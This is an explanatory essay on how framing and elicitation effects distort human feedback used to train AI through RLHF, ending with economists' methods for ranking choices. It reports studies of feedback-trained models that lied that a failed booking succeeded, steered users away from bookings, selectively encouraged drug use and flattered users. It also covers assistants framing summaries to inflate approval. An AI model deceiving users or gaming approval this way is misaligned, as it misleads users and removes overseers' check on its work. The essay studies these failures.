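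Writing down reasons has had mixed effects on framing. In one experiment, Miller and Fagley (1991) asked people to explain their choice before making it, and the difference in choices between the lives-saved and lives-lost versions disappeared. Sieck and Yates (1997) used the same problem and one about lotteries, and found in three experiments that writing reduced the difference without eliminating it. These studies test whether answers converge between groups, since different participants saw each frame. They don't show whether giving reasons improves the answers. Benjamin and colleagues note that justifying a choice can make people worse at some tasks, such as puzzles that depend on a sudden insight.

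Framing also seems to affect people who enjoy thinking hard. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003) identified such people with a questionnaire and found that framing influenced them about as much as it influenced others when they saw only one version of a problem. When participants saw both versions, those who enjoyed thinking were more likely to give the same answer twice, but that answer still depended on which version they had seen first.

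Discussion can reduce framing effects if it brings in what the frame left out. The political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) had people read an article about campaign finance that stressed either free speech or the power of special interests. The article's influence on their opinions persisted when they talked only with others who had read the same version, but disappeared when they talked in groups whose members had read different versions. People in the mixed groups converged from different starting points, although the two articles gave different reasons, whereas "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome. They may have converged because everyone had now heard both sides, or partly because people in conversation tend to accommodate one another.

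The groups that had read the same version are more worrying for anyone hoping to base an AI's aim on reflective approval. Their members discussed the issue, as a theory of reflection requires, and kept the opinions they had formed from the article. A dialogue with an AI system that starts from one description of an issue could have the same result unless the procedure includes the other descriptions.

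Professional training doesn't reliably protect people from these effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other highly educated people versions of the trolley problem and the disease problem. The order of the scenarios and the wording influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, even among philosophers who said they specialised in such questions. Asking participants to pause and consider how they would respond to a different version of the case made no detectable difference. But the pause was short, and nobody pointed out contradictions in participants' own answers. The experiment therefore didn't test whether philosophers who started from different versions would agree after working through any contradictions.

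## Does human feedback used to train AI show the same effects?

RLHF relies mostly on quick judgments. If these judgments depend on how raters are asked, a reward model will learn the effects of the rating form as well as what people want. Whether developers can separate the two depends partly on how they convert ratings into rewards.

### One score for every way of asking

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between the scores:

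P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. In training, the developer adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If many raters have compared the same pair, the best-fitting gap is ln(share preferring A / share preferring B).

The formula allows for inconsistency, since it doesn't require everyone to choose the better answer, but it has no term for how the judgments were elicited. According to *Aligning to Illusions*, the usual practice assumes that judgments are "method-independent", and therefore that labels from different raters, wordings and contexts are interchangeable and one label per pair is enough.

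Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A under one wording of the instructions, and 40% under another that the company considers equivalent. The reward gap then depends on how many labels came from each wording:

| Labels from the second wording | Raters preferring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| Half | 60% | 0.41 |
| Three quarters | 50% | 0 |
| All | 40% | −0.41 |

Once more than three quarters of the labels come from the second wording, the gap between A and B changes sign, and training pushes the language model towards B. Collecting more labels in the same proportions gives a more precise estimate of the same gap, but it doesn't show that the wording matters, because the company would also see 60% if six in ten raters always preferred A, whatever the wording. A company that uses only one wording can't compare labels across wordings to find the effect.

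### Do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar requests, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

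Both figures include differences that a rater could have good reason for. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same answer from the AI. In nearly all the others, the person scored different answers to the same request. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of requests, and four of those pairs differ in ways that ought to matter. In one pair, for example, one request asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score, as Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expected.

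They then narrowed the PRISM data to 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer to the same request, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by judgment:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct explanation of the rules of geocaching | 89 and 15 |
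| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

The percentages describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the dataset. The sorting was also partly circular. One of the main signs of a non-attitude was that the researchers couldn't think of any preference someone might hold about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that category.

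A score also differs from the comparisons that RLHF usually collects. Someone may not know what score to give a greeting and still reliably prefer it to an insult, much as the business students in the anchoring experiment ranked the two wines sensibly but priced them arbitrarily.

The three pairs in PluriHarms that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent are a better test of framing. In 71% of 281 observations, the two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. The pairs differed a lot:

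| Subject of both requests | Difference between average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 0.0 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 1.1 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 14.9 | 24% |

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the decision about the reactor pair could be disputed. One request is about increasing reactivity rapidly, which sounds like sabotage, and the other is about maximising power, which might sound more like reckless engineering. A rater who noticed this difference could have a settled view of harm and still score the two requests differently.

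### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. To measure inconsistency, they compared the variation in each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the variation across random sets of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

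They then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority view. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 of the 150 labels (11%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 changes, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would change if they removed half of the raters at random, and with only five votes per request, some close calls would probably change anyway.

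Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they sought out borderline requests, whose ratings could easily change. They aimed for 64% of their requests to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm. A dataset with more ordinary requests would presumably be less sensitive to the choice of raters.

The "consistent" raters also may not be the better ones. Requests within a theme range from mild to severe, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them will give more varied scores than someone who rates the whole theme as dangerous. This could partly explain why the consistent raters looked stricter. A developer who keeps only those raters may be choosing a stricter standard of harm while believing she has removed noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

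### Scores against comparisons

Feedback on AI answers shows a close counterpart to preference reversals between choices and prices, since developers can ask for a score for each answer or a choice between two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports both kinds of feedback on answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Raters scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, said which of two answers was better or that they were equal. The scores and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons.

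The 58% overstates how often preferences reversed, because it also counts cases where one method produced a tie and the other a winner. People rated about 80% of the answers above 4 out of 7, so there must have been many ties, and someone who gives two answers a 6 can still slightly prefer one of them. Raters also disagreed when they used the same method. One person's choices matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. So much of the 58% would probably remain if people had been asked to choose both times, instead of choosing once and rating once.

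Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. Bansal and colleagues found cases in which people scored the more informative answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw both. This resembles the prominence effect, in which people rely more on the most important attribute when they choose.

The method also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5, and had each select the best of several answers by Alpaca. Human judges then compared the selected answers with those of a reference model. The table shows how much each selection method improved on Alpaca's win rate:

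| How people judged the results | Trained on scores | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing between answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By scoring each answer | 5 points | 4 points |

A company that tests by choice would conclude that training on choices is clearly better, while one that tests by score would see almost no difference. Neither test can show which training method is closer to what people want, because each uses one of the two methods in dispute.

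Bansal and colleagues dropped "equal" answers before training on choices, since the form of the Bradley-Terry model they used can't learn from ties. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) lists nine algorithms that adjust a system step by step to a person's judgments. Only one of them models indifference, and none models a preference that the person hasn't settled. Even if raters can answer "I don't know", these algorithms can't use that answer.

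### Changing the question on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's answers. They taught participants a simple driving game in which players lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants then compared short clips of play. A clip can look good because the car earns many points, or because its moves are close to the best ones available. A car that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal may earn more points than another car even though its moves are worse.

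In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's points next to it, another saw a measure of how far the play fell short of the best possible, and a third saw neither number. The first two groups had about 40 people each, and their choices shifted towards the number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. As with defaults, some may have taken the number as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

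Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Three groups of nine people each answered a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", one about immediate outcomes, or one about good decision-making. The question about outcomes shifted choices slightly towards points. The question about decision-making shifted them towards good play, but that shift could easily have been due to chance. In a version of the game with random events, neither the decision-making question nor a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", reliably shifted choices in the intended direction, though the new question did shift them towards a different standard.

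All the participants had learned the same scoring rules, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could change their answers without changing the goal. This fits the hypothesis that preferences are fixed and the method of asking biases how people report them. But the questions weren't equivalent, since a clip can have a better immediate outcome and still show worse play. The difference between these standards also largely disappears in most chatbot training, where people judge single answers. The researchers wanted people to conform to the learning algorithm's assumptions, and a developer who achieves this will have more consistent data whether or not it is closer to what people would approve of.

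### Do raters notice when their answer is swapped?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu applied the choice blindness experiment to AI feedback. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset used in RLHF. After four of each worker's choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Workers explicitly objected in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. This is close to the result of the original experiment, which used photographs of faces.

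The explanations contain more information than the detection rate. AI raters, with some manual checking, traced each one to its likely source:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer on the screen | 21% |
| Neither answer in particular | 35.5% |

In more than a third of the cases, people didn't mention the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so some trace of that choice had survived. Nine participants who had never objected later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

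Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether silent participants noticed the swap, because a platform that collects only labels would record the same corrupted data either way. But in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the platform records the first click before asking for any explanation. The experiment shows that raters wouldn't reliably catch a recording error, and that their written reasons are weak evidence of why they chose an answer. Wu mentions one such error, a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated answers, that was discovered only months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

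As with the photographs, failing to notice the switch doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Testing this would require repeating the comparison, which Wu leaves to future work. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%. That suggests many of the choices were close, but people with firm and opposite tastes would also disagree this often.

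### How much do wrong labels matter?

In a separate simulation, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. For the smaller of two models, the results were:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy on test pairs | Test pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The average reward gap shrank much faster than accuracy. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. If 80% of raters prefer A and 30% of all labels are reversed at random, the recorded share preferring A falls to 62%. The reward gap drops from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still has the higher reward. Random reversals move every pair towards 50%, but they don't change which answer is preferred unless more than half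 of the labels are reversed. A wording effect can change which answer is preferred, as in the earlier example.

Wu also reversed every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. This changed 40% of the smaller model's rankings, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs is nearer to what one-sided wording might do, since people tend to be easiest to influence when they have no strong preference. But reversing all of them is an extreme case, and the finding that 91% of swaps went undetected can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong in real data.

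When half of the labels were wrong, the reward model was no better than chance at selecting good answers from 64 candidates. Yet the scores it gave its own selections kept rising as the number of candidates grew. A developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

### Can more raters or better models correct for this?

Averaging across many raters can cancel out individual inconsistencies, but only if the wording doesn't shift the average. The two technical pairs in PluriHarms illustrate both cases. For the requests about an app, more than a fifth of raters gave the two wordings very different scores, but the averages were only a point apart, so a large group would have reached the same verdict with either wording. For the requests about a reactor, the averages differed by 15 points, and adding more raters would only have confirmed the difference. Averaging also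 helps less when an assistant adapts to individuals, because it needs to know each user's own target.

A more sophisticated reply is to add a term for the elicitation. Let d be the true reward gap and b the shift that a wording causes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

In the example with 80% and 40%, d + b₁ must equal 1.39 for the first wording and d + b₂ must equal −0.41 for the second. If the shifts are equal and opposite, d is 0.49. If the first wording is neutral, d is 1.39, and if the second is neutral, d is −0.41. All three values of d fit the data perfectly. Fitting the model therefore gives the difference between the two wordings' effects, but someone has to decide which wording, if any, counts as unbiased.

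For some effects this decision is easy. Hardly anyone thinks an answer is better because it appears on the left, so a developer can show each pair in both orders and cancel the effect. It is much harder to decide whether "harmful" or "dangerous" is the neutral word.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could fit such patterns, and that training on a weak preference can be reasonable. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, that is information about her. But they object that the same model may treat a non-attitude, which carries no information about values, as a weak preference. A developer needs to repeat some questions to tell the two apart. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget, so cost is not a good reason to skip the check entirely. They add that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates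 the same output twice.

The strongest reply is that many comparisons aren't close. If one answer is correct and the other is nonsense, a change of wording is unlikely to matter. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, and Bansal and colleagues found that answers were closer in quality when scores and choices disagreed than when they agreed. This fits the partial hypothesis. It should reassure someone training a model to write working code more than someone using close calls to decide when a model should refuse a request.

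### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Developers can also rely less on human comparisons. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and that reward doesn't depend on any rater's wording, although somebody still has to choose the tests. The tasks that programs can check are mostly those where people's judgments were least in doubt. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that human feedback remains central in safety training, but they give no figures for how much training still uses it.

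For the remaining tasks, developers can have a language model judge the answers. AI judges don't get tired, and developers can cheaply ask them the same question in a hundred ways. But their verdicts also depend on whether they score answers or choose between them. When Bansal and colleagues collected both scores and choices from GPT-3.5, the two disagreed in 59.4% of 42,000 comparisons, almost the same rate as for people and with the same caveat about ties. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that judges are more likely to favour an answer for its position or length when comparing answers than when scoring each one separately. Comparisons can also produce circular rankings.

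Wu tested fifteen AI judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, by calmly telling them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. However, unlike the human participants, the judges could reread their earlier reasoning. When Wu had them initially state their choice without giving reasons, four became much more likely to accept the false claim. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 52% of the time, up from 1.5%.

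Most judges also changed their choice when Wu disagreed with it. When Wu correctly described a judge's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical judge switched 91% of the time. An automated training system would have no reason to send such a message, so this matters more where a person discusses the verdict with the judge. Stronger models may also switch less often.

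An AI judge can make the answers more consistent, but even a perfectly consistent one wouldn't show developers which way of asking people gives the answer those people would endorse. If developers check the judge against human labels, they have to choose how to collect those labels, and a judge that matches people's choices may not match their scores. If they give it written principles instead, its verdicts may depend on how the principles are worded.

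## What happens when an AI can influence how it is judged?

In the experiments on framing, defaults and ratings, a researcher or a company decided how to present the question. But an AI assistant can influence how the question is presented to its user, because it writes much of what she reads before she judges its work.

Take the assistant that declines meeting invitations. Suppose that it sends the user a summary every Friday and asks whether she approves of its decisions. Let x be the outcome (which invitations it declined) and e the elicitation (how the summary presents them). The share of users who approve, A(x, e), depends on both. With invented numbers:

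| Version | Decisions | Summary | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Plain list | 60% |
| Better decisions | Improved | Plain list | 65% |
| Better presentation | Current | "You won back four hours this week" | 80% |

If the developer rewards approval, training favours whichever combination of x and e gives the highest A(x, e). The assistant can improve both, but the new headline raises approval four times as much as the better decisions do. The headline could also hide a decline in quality. If worse decisions lower approval by five points and the effects add up, worse decisions with the headline get 75%, still more than better decisions with the plain list. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the company sees only that approval is rising.

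### When there is no earlier answer to distort

Suppose a user firmly wants to attend every team meeting, but her assistant declines one and hides this from her. She approves of the assistant's work, but she would have disapproved if she had known. The difference between these two judgments shows how far the assistant distorted her judgment.

The headline about four hours is different because it is true, but "You missed four chances to see colleagues" might be just as true. If she has no settled view about lunches with colleagues, each headline may lead her to a sincere answer, and she may have had no earlier answer for them to distort. The plain list is also a way of presenting the decisions, so it can't serve as the undistorted version.

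The favourable headline can still be a problem. The company treats approval as evidence that the assistant decides well, but the assistant partly produced that approval, so it no longer works as a check on the assistant's decisions. If the partial hypothesis is correct, a well-chosen headline might persuade her to approve of decisions about lunches, but not of a cancelled doctor's appointment.

### Which of a person's preferences should count?

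Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, to the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. θ includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The total reward for the same sequence of actions therefore depends on which θ's reward function is used to calculate it.

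In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. These are his evaluations of each action, treating one step as a day:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

If Bob starts in his original state, we can add up the rewards for a system that never shows him the theories and one that always does:

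| Which preferences count | Two days: never / always | Three days: never / always |
|---|---|---|
| His initial ones | **20** / −200 | **30** / −300 |
| Those he has on each day | **20** / 0 | 30 / **100** |
| His final ones | 20 / **200** | 30 / **300** |

Original Bob never wants to see the theories, so a system that follows his initial preferences leaves him alone. A system that follows his final preferences converts him, because the converted Bob approves of everything that led to his conversion. For a system that follows his preferences from day to day, showing him the theories is 110 points worse than doing nothing on the first day and 90 points better on each later day, so converting him has the higher total by the third day.

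Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with an irreversible change between two reward functions. If the system can achieve a higher average reward after changing the person than it ever could without changing her, then following her moment-by-moment preferences favours changing her, provided the system plans far enough ahead. Short-sighted planning doesn't solve the problem, because it favours other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but reduces trust later, and a system that plans only for today doesn't account for the lost trust.

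Initial preferences seem the right standard for Bob only because he starts out with preferences that most readers share. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first encounters him, following his initial preferences means showing him the theories forever and winning him back if he drifts away. Following initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

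Carroll and colleagues argue that no rule always selects the right preferences. In their example, Diana is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would accept nudging Diana but not converting Bob, yet a rule based only on the numbers has to treat them alike, so somebody must decide which change is an improvement.

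They compare ordinary RLHF to judging by final preferences, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The comparison is loose, since a paid rater who reads one answer is unlikely to change as much as Bob does.

### Adding the way of asking to the model

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from her at that moment. If she chooses one option but puts a higher price on another, this definition gives her a different reward function depending on whether the technique learns from her choices or her prices. Their model has no separate term for how she is asked.

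In Kanwal and Tran's model, a person's next preferences and beliefs depend on the AI's action and on the "interaction structure", which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. They treat the AI's action as the product of training and the interaction structure as the responsibility of designers and institutions. This distinction helps locate the cause of a change. If users start approving of more declined meetings after a redesign of the settings page, the designers probably caused the change, not the AI.

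The division is harder to maintain for an assistant that communicates in sentences. When it writes "I won you back four hours", it reports what it did and frames it at the same time. Kanwal and Tran do allow a system to consider the effects of framing when it plans. It would need this ability to avoid manipulating people, but the ability would also help it manipulate them.

They conclude that alignment is mainly about governing how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences. A system should still try to improve a person's life, but only within certain limits on its influence. They present this as a framework and don't test it on users.

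### What happens when models are trained on approval?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asked for a booking but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

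The researchers then had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but began to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A user who is lied to still wants a ticket and wrongly believes that she has one. The remark about the weather may be true, and it works by making her want the ticket less.

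In another scenario, users discussed temptations such as drug use, and some rated the model well when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Mixing in safety training data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the data.

This experiment shows only that ratings changed, because it had no real users whose beliefs or preferences could change. The researchers also designed some of the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the results show what training can do with such users but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues point to a study with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that RLHF can lead models to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. In that study people's beliefs changed, and because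 the questions have right answers, researchers can show that the approval was mistaken.

### Do people's own judgments change?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them excessively, in personal conflicts, where there is no answer key. They gave 11 models posts by people whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

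They then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict of this kind and imagined being the person at fault. They saw an AI response that either affirmed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the model to be either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic AI made this difference:

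| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants in both experiments also rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. So the same conversation changed people's judgments about who was right, their stated intentions and their ratings of the responses. The experiments don't separate beliefs about what happened from views about how people should behave, and a judgment about who was right combines both. Participants answered straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the change lasted or whether it stopped anyone from apologising.

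The sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be how they influenced people, and it fits the theories that a judgment depends on which considerations come to mind. An AI could have this effect without saying anything false.

The experiments compared an affirming AI with one that didn't affirm the user and had no group without an AI, so they can't show how much of the gap came from people growing more confident in one group and how much from people growing less confident in the other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies add a third AI that challenges the user. If conversations with an agreeable AI make conversations with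 people less satisfying, as they do according to the title, they may change preferences as well as ratings by making the alternative to the AI less attractive.

Ratings may also discourage honesty without rewarding extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an "objective" AI an average score of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. But they didn't rate the ordinary version of the AI significantly differently from the sycophantic versions. Training on these ratings would penalise a model for becoming more objective but do little to make it more flattering. The objective AI was also more likely than the ordinary version to reduce people's confidence, with odds about five times as high (plausible range 2 to 14). Whether that loss of confidence is bad depends on whether the person was right. The AI's behaviour therefore changed people's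 ratings and, judging by their confidence, probably their beliefs too.

### Do people regret what they approved of?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to hand over moral judgments to the AI or act against her own values. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand showing a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% showed at least some.

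In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't show that the AI's influence caused the approval, because people who like to be told what to do may give better ratings to an AI that does so. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, so the rated conversations may not be typical.

The study's only evidence of what happened afterwards came from what users said later in the same conversation. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many quickly regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and often acted on them, sometimes by ending relationships. Most of these users expressed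 no regret and went on believing the theories.

The users who expressed regret seem to have had some standard of their own that the messages violated, which would fit the fixed hypothesis or the partial one. However, many of the messages led to rejection or a worse conflict, and someone might disown a message because it failed. The study also doesn't show that these users had given the AI's drafts a thumbs-up. Their cases suggest that people can go along with a draft without endorsing it later, but not how often this happens.

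The users who kept their new beliefs are a harder case for an approach based on reflective endorsement. If surveyed a month later, they might still have approved of the conversations, because their approval would depend on their new beliefs. The converted Bob approves of his conversion for the same reason.

Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which a conversation distorted someone's value judgments, the change that matters most here. But their method could find such a case only if the user noticed the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone who first formed a view during the conversation would have no change to notice.

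### Doesn't all advice influence people?

Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, pointing out that societies deliberately shape preferences through moral education and the treatment of addiction. A doctor who describes an operation has to frame it in some way, and a good teacher changes what her pupils want to read. Carroll and colleagues add that influence may be the main reason to want an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

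This is a good reply to anyone who wants AI systems to have no influence, but it is less reassuring about systems trained on approval. A patient can usually assume that her doctor didn't test hundreds of descriptions on thousands of people and keep the ones that most often won agreement. Training on approval does something close to this, and it can produce a different description for each type of patient. Advertisers also test their wording, but people know that advertisers want to sell them something and can discount what they read.

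So a designer needs some way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Carroll and colleagues propose "unambiguous desirability". Let π be the system's policy, π₀ the policy of doing nothing, and EU_θ the expected total reward according to cognitive state θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ that the person could reach.

The test requires every version of the person to consider the system at least as good as no intervention. This rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects, and nudging Diana, because the tired Diana objects. Carroll and colleagues admit that the test may often permit only inaction, and Kanwal and Tran criticise it for this reason.

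Doing nothing is also hard to define when the influence comes from wording. An assistant that asks for approval has to use some words, and if it never asks, its decisions stand by default. For a social media feed, doing nothing could mean that the person doesn't use it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which giving up Facebook before the 2018 American election reduced political polarisation and improved reported well-being. That suggests the platform was influencing people's attitudes, but leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts and news, so the study can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

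Kanwal and Tran propose five limits of their own. Each is harder to apply when a person has no settled answer:

| Limit | What it requires | Difficulty on an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't set her immediate wants against her longer-term commitments | Several answers may fit her commitments equally well |
| Reflective endorsement | She approves when she looks back at the end | The influence may have produced her approval |
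| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast compared with a baseline | Someone has to choose the baseline and the limit |
| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences | A true but one-sided summary may pass |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants | She still needs some description of the options |

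They leave others to set the baselines and limits, and suggest, for instance, comparing an educational AI with a human tutor. They also note that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving that person alone would preserve the harm.

Sharma and colleagues instead ask whether the person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgments and actions are true to her own values. By this standard, taking advice from an AI isn't a problem in itself. They describe values as deep principles that people must discover for themselves, which assumes that there is something to discover. That assumption may well hold for a user's commitment to her family, but it is less plausible for the question of how many lunches with colleagues she should miss.

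Some of these tests work even if the user has no prior answer. A designer can check whether the Friday summary gets the facts right, and whether the user can still accept an invitation that the assistant declined. These checks would catch the model that lied about the booking, but the designer couldn't use them to decide whether to write that the user won back four hours or that she missed four chances to see colleagues.

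## What can an AI track if approval depends on how it is asked for?

A designer may not find a neutral headline for the Friday summary, but she can still check which of the user's judgments stay the same under both. Economists face a similar problem because they usually judge a policy by what people would choose for themselves, and framing effects can make those choices contradict each other. Two of their methods for handling such choices also apply to AI.

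### Ranking only what a person never reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank option x above option y only if, under every frame, the person never chooses y when x is available. A frame is any feature of the choice, such as its wording, timing or a preset option, that may influence people but the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are.

Suppose the assistant can accept all of the user's lunch invitations from colleagues, one a week, or none. She makes these choices when the question mentions saving time and when it mentions seeing colleagues:

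| Options on offer | Question mentions time | Question mentions colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All, one a week | One a week | All |
| All, none | All | All |
| One a week, none | One a week | One a week |
| All, one a week, none | One a week | All |

She never chooses "none" when there is an alternative, so both of the other options rank above it. But her choice between "all" and "one a week" depends on the question, so neither ranks above the other. The assistant learns that it shouldn't decline every lunch, but not how many to accept. The partial hypothesis predicts this kind of partial ranking.

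An AI can't always fill such gaps by combining the rankings it has. Bernheim and Rangel give an example with three options and no framing. Someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but chooses a when all three are available. Option a ranks above b, and b ranks above c, but a doesn't rank above c because she chooses c when those two are the only options.

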